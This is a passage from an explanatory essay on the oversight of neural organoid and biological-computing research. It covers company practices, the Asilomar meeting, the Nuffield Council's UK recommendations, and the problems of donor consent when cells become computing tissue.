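According to the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, the society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and the 2021 version did not fully address assembloids. Several participants thought the society might lack the expertise to judge sentience.

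### Companies

University scientists follow such guidelines partly because they need grants and want to publish in journals. A company that is funded by investors and publishes nothing doesn't have these reasons to follow them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that a growing amount of organoid research takes place in the private sector, where it may not go through any established ethics review.

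FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for access to its organoids. Users don't have to say what they plan to do with them, according to a November 2025 report in *Nature* that the Nuffield Council cites. This doesn't mean anyone has misused the organoids, and customers with commercial ideas have good reason to keep them private. But FinalSpark can't judge whether an experiment is worth doing without knowing its purpose. It could ask customers to state this on a short confidential form. It could also limit how strongly and how long anyone can stimulate the tissue, which wouldn't require customers to reveal anything.

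Cortical Labs could do the same for people who use its neurons over the internet. It has less control over a CL1 it has sold, because the buyer can keep it in a private laboratory. The company could attach conditions to the sale, but it would have trouble checking whether buyers followed them.

Both companies work with bioethicists, who can spot a problem early, while an experiment is still easy to change. But each company chooses its own advisers and can ignore them unless it gives them the power to stop an experiment.

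Governments have some leverage over the work they fund. The US National Science Foundation has invested millions of dollars in biocomputing and could make independent review a condition of its grants. It could not impose that condition on a data centre funded by private investors.

### The call in *Science* and the meeting at Asilomar

In November 2025 the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca and 16 co-authors called in *Science* for "a continuing international process to watch, and to guide" organoid research. Collins explains in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that earlier attempts at specific guidelines had struggled to keep up with the science. Pașca was asking for oversight of his own work, since his laboratory built the assembloid with a pain pathway and transplanted human organoids into rats.

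That month Pașca and a co-author, the law professor Hank Greely, brought together more than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and others at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA 50 years earlier. KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) reports that scientists and patient advocates often stressed the need to find cures quickly. Bioethicists were more likely to talk about donors' consent and discouraging attempts to enhance the brains of animals or people.

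The Asilomar Conference's report, published the following year, describes agreement on three urgent needs: continuous monitoring of the field, better communication between researchers and the public, and guidance broad enough to cover the main ethical problems before they arise. Seven working groups also reached similar conclusions about oversight. They wanted a system that was international, included non-scientists, worked openly, responded quickly and created little paperwork. One group wanted it to advise local ethics committees on difficult cases.

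Participants did not settle who would run the system, who would pay for it or whom it would answer to. They considered existing bodies such as the World Health Organization, which have established reputations but other priorities. A new organisation could concentrate on organoids but would have to raise money before proving its value. Greely told Undark that most people seemed to want "something looking at this field", but he saw no obvious consensus on what that should be or what "looking at" meant.

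The groups generally preferred guidance to binding rules. Journals could ask for proof of ethics review, and funders could make grants conditional on compliance, but the groups didn't work out the details. These methods would have little effect on a company that needs neither grants nor publications. The report recommends spending two or three years on a first set of guidelines and a system for monitoring the field, with more industry participation. A working system is therefore unlikely before 2028.

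Collins described a broad feeling at the meeting that firm prohibitions could put important treatments at risk because the field is moving so fast. This is a reasonable worry about medical research but a weak argument against limits on computing, where no patients are waiting for the results. The field's speed is a reason to review prohibitions regularly, but it doesn't show that there should be none.

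The working groups listed the risks that an oversight system would be too bureaucratic, run out of money, lose scientists' support or slow ethical research unnecessarily. They didn't list the risk that it would fail to notice tissue that was suffering. Most participants probably thought this too remote to worry about yet, but a system designed mainly to avoid burdening researchers might not be good at noticing suffering later.

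### The Nuffield Council's recommendations

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics made nine recommendations for the UK in May 2026.

| | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government | Work out options for regulating new biotechnologies by law in future |
| 2 | An alliance of tissue banks, regulators, journal editors, neuroscientists and funders | Write guidance on organoid research, including a shared definition of sentience and features that may indicate it |
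| 3 | Tissue banks | Refuse requests from abroad for uses that would be illegal or fall below ethical standards in the UK |
| 4 | Research funders | Pay for studies of what the British public thinks |
| 5 | Universities and companies | Keep a record of every project that uses neural organoids |
| 6 | Tissue banks, research institutions, funders and regulators | Discuss how to collect these records centrally |
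| 7 | The Home Office | Update its 2016 guidance on putting human material into animals |
| 8 | Research institutions and tissue banks | Review consent forms, and mention organoids where donors' cells might realistically become them |
| 9 | Scientists and journal editors | Use standard terms and communicate honestly about the research |

The second recommendation is the most important for tissue that might be sentient. The Council wants warning signs to trigger closer ethical review rather than automatically stop the research. It also wants the guidance to be useful to companies, although they would be free to ignore it.

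The seventh recommendation is overdue. The Home Office based its guidance on a 2011 report that predates the first neural organoids. That report recommended extra scrutiny for experiments that might make an animal's brain work in a more "human-like" way, but didn't define "human-like".

The third recommendation deals with tissue that leaves the country, but people can now use tissue in another country remotely. Liu and colleagues ran their Braille experiment from Bristol on FinalSpark's organoids. Under the fifth recommendation, their university would record such a project, but a British law that covered only organoids grown or kept in the UK would not apply to it.

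### Is it too early for a law?

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks a law on neural organoids would be premature, mainly because current organoids lack the complexity that might suggest they are becoming sentient, and it knows of no other evidence that they need legal protection. It also notes that Parliament changes the law slowly, so an act written for today's organoids might soon be out of date. Restrictions introduced too early can also be out of proportion to the risk.

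The Council also sees risks in waiting, so it wants the government to prepare options now. Scientists may be unsure what they are allowed to do, which could discourage useful work, and a scandal could push Parliament into passing a hasty law.

Waiting also gives an industry time to grow. At the CL1's price of about $35,000, replacing the 20 units in the Singapore data centre would cost about $700,000. Replacing the 1,000 units planned for the site would cost about $35 million, and by then customers would depend on them. Biologists could pause their work on recombinant DNA fairly easily because they did so before companies had built businesses on it. A government that waits until biological computers are common may have better evidence but face much stronger opposition.

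The Council argues convincingly against a law that limits what people may grow. Such a law would need a threshold, and scientists can't yet say where it should be. If Parliament set it in the wrong place, the law could delay research on epilepsy or autism without protecting anything that can feel.

A law could require companies to register their projects, state the purpose and show that the donors had agreed. It wouldn't need a threshold for sentience, so it could be justified even though present organoids are probably not sentient. The Council accepts that only legislation can make companies contribute to a national register. Officials would need to define which cultures the register covered, and laboratories would have more paperwork. A UK register would also do little by itself about the two best-known companies, which are based in Australia and Switzerland. Still, it would show how many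 devices were in use in the UK, and what for, before the government had to make harder decisions.

Waiting for evidence of sentience is also risky because no current test could provide clear evidence, so there might never be an obvious moment to act. If the Council's proposed alliance agreed on a list of warning signs, the government could decide in advance which ones would lead to a new law.

### What donors agree to

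Many people who give cells for research sign a broad consent form, which lets scientists use the cells in future studies that nobody has planned yet. In July 2026 a group of researchers argued in the *Nature* article *Researchers are building computers that run on brain organoids* (2026) that broad consent may not be enough for biological computers. They warned that people who give tissue for biomedical research might have no idea where it could end up. Their example, reported in Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026), was someone who donates tissue to help cancer research and doesn't imagine that it could become part of a computer. Consent forms rarely mention computing, engineering or commercial technology.

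The researchers compared this with what happened to the Havasupai, a Native American tribe. In the 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood for diabetes research. Years later they discovered that scientists had also used it to study mental illness and the tribe's ancestry, and the dispute went to court. In both cases, people gave part of their bodies for a purpose they cared about, and scientists used it for another. The cases differ in that many stem-cell donors have signed forms that allow a wide range of uses.

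British law also emphasizes medicine. The Human Tissue Act requires consent for research "in connection with disorders, or the functioning, of the human body", and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks this covers collecting cells to make organoids. That wording fits an epilepsy study better than a product that contains neurons.

Broad consent is inexpensive and lets scientists follow up a discovery without finding every donor again. It also covers uses that nobody can foresee. Nobody could have told donors 20 years ago that their cells might be used to play Pong. Participants at Asilomar worried that asking permission for every use could make valuable research unworkable, but also that a vague consent form doesn't respect donors who would object to particular uses. They reached no consensus.

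Some donors would accept general stem-cell research but object to anything involving brain tissue, or to putting that tissue into an animal. Others might have religious objections to combining brain tissue with a machine. Participants also discussed people who fear that an organoid could retain the donor's memories. There is no scientific reason to expect this, but a donor who believes it has a strong reason to want to know whether their cells will be used to make organoids.

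The cells' long life makes the problem worse. In The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, the law professor Nita Farahany points out that organoids can live for 1,000 days or more. Laboratories can store stem cell lines indefinitely. Donors have a right to withdraw their consent, but withdrawing may have no practical effect once scientists have turned their cells into a line. An organoid always carries its donor's genes, so it can never be completely anonymous. Yet laboratories often have no record of who the donor was, which makes it hard to ask for permission again.

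Greely wants more than "a blanket consent" for controversial research. In The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, he treats consent and the welfare of animals given transplants as more reasonable priorities for now than the possibility that organoids feel pain. He is right that these problems already exist, but better consent forms wouldn't help an organoid that could suffer, so there is still a need to watch for that possibility.

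### What people say about it

In a Japanese public survey, 36% of participants refused broad consent when they learned that scientists might use their cells to make brain organoids. They wanted an explanation first or control over later uses, or they distrusted the researchers or their institutions. The question was about brain organoids in general, so it doesn't show how many people would refuse to let a company build a computer with their cells. Scientists who work with brain organoids disagree about whether broad consent is ethically acceptable.

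Other studies help explain why people object, but are less informative about how many do. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes American research by the sociologist John Evans in which some participants saw an organoid as an extension of the donor, or thought a metaphysical connection remained between them. People were also less supportive of transplants when researchers described the animals as "humanised". This suggests that a survey's wording can change its result, and people might well respond differently to "a computer made of human brain" than to "a device that contains cultured neurons".

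People also disagree about how much control donors should have. In a public engagement exercise in several European countries, most participants wanted some restrictions on broad consent. They also wanted clear information about who would own the tissue and how any profits would be shared. But in a 2017 British exercise on human tissue in general, some participants thought more restrictive consent could put them off taking part. Nobody has yet studied what the British public thinks about neural organoids.

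Two common alternatives to broad consent are dynamic consent and tiered consent. With dynamic consent, researchers stay in touch with donors, who can change their choices as new uses appear. This gives donors the most control, but it costs money and some people don't want further contact. With tiered consent, donors choose from a list of uses when they give their cells. A form could ask separately about medical research, transplants into animals and commercial computing. It would not cover uses that nobody had foreseen, but biological computing is now known and can be listed.

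### New cells, renewed consent or a committee

Researchers writing in *Nature* proposed an order of preference, which Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* summarises. Scientists should first try to create new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If they can't, they should ask earlier donors to renew their consent. If neither is possible, an independent ethics committee should decide whether scientists can use existing lines.

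Biological computing should rarely need the last option, because a computer doesn't need neurons from anyone in particular. Someone who studies a rare disease may need cells from one of the few people who have it, and may be unable to replace a line whose donor has died. A computing company can instead recruit adults who know what it plans to build, since technicians can make stem cells from a blood sample. Making a new line takes time and skill, and it may behave differently from one that scientists have studied for years, but a company selling computers can reasonably be expected to accept these drawbacks.

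Scientists have a better case for using an existing cell line when they want to repeat an earlier experiment, because changing the cells could change the result. DishBrain is an awkward example because its human cells came from newborns, who couldn't consent. The donors could perhaps consent as adults, but only if someone could find them.

The order of preference would work only if someone outside the company decided when a step was impossible. Otherwise a company could say that new donors were too expensive and go straight to the committee. For explicit consent, donors also need to know that their cells will become living neurons in a product, that the company may profit from them, and that scientists can't completely rule out that larger tissues will feel something. A form that described the work as "brain-inspired computing" would leave out the main thing a donor might object to.

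### What a donor can't decide

A donor who agreed to all of this would have no complaint about how the company used her cells. But if the tissue could suffer, her consent would not make that acceptable, because the suffering would not be hers. Similarly, donating sperm or eggs doesn't give someone the right to decide how other people may treat the resulting child. Parents can agree to some things for a child, but they are supposed to act for the child's good. A cell donor has no such duty towards an assembloid and may never learn that it exists.

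Donors could still protect the tissue indirectly by setting conditions. A donor might allow flat cultures but not assembloids, or require the company to stop if certain warning signs appeared. This would help only if donors cared enough to set conditions, and a company could look for donors who set none.

A donor's right to withdraw could conflict with the tissue's interests. If she withdraws, the company would normally destroy her remaining cells. But if those cells had grown into a sentient assembloid whose life was going well, destroying it might wrong the assembloid. If it was suffering, the donor's wish to continue the experiment would be no reason to keep it alive. Someone would have to decide based on the assembloid's interests. The independent committees proposed in *Nature* could do this, but only if they treated the tissue as something that might have interests. They would already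 be reviewing the ethics of each project as well as the origin of its cells.
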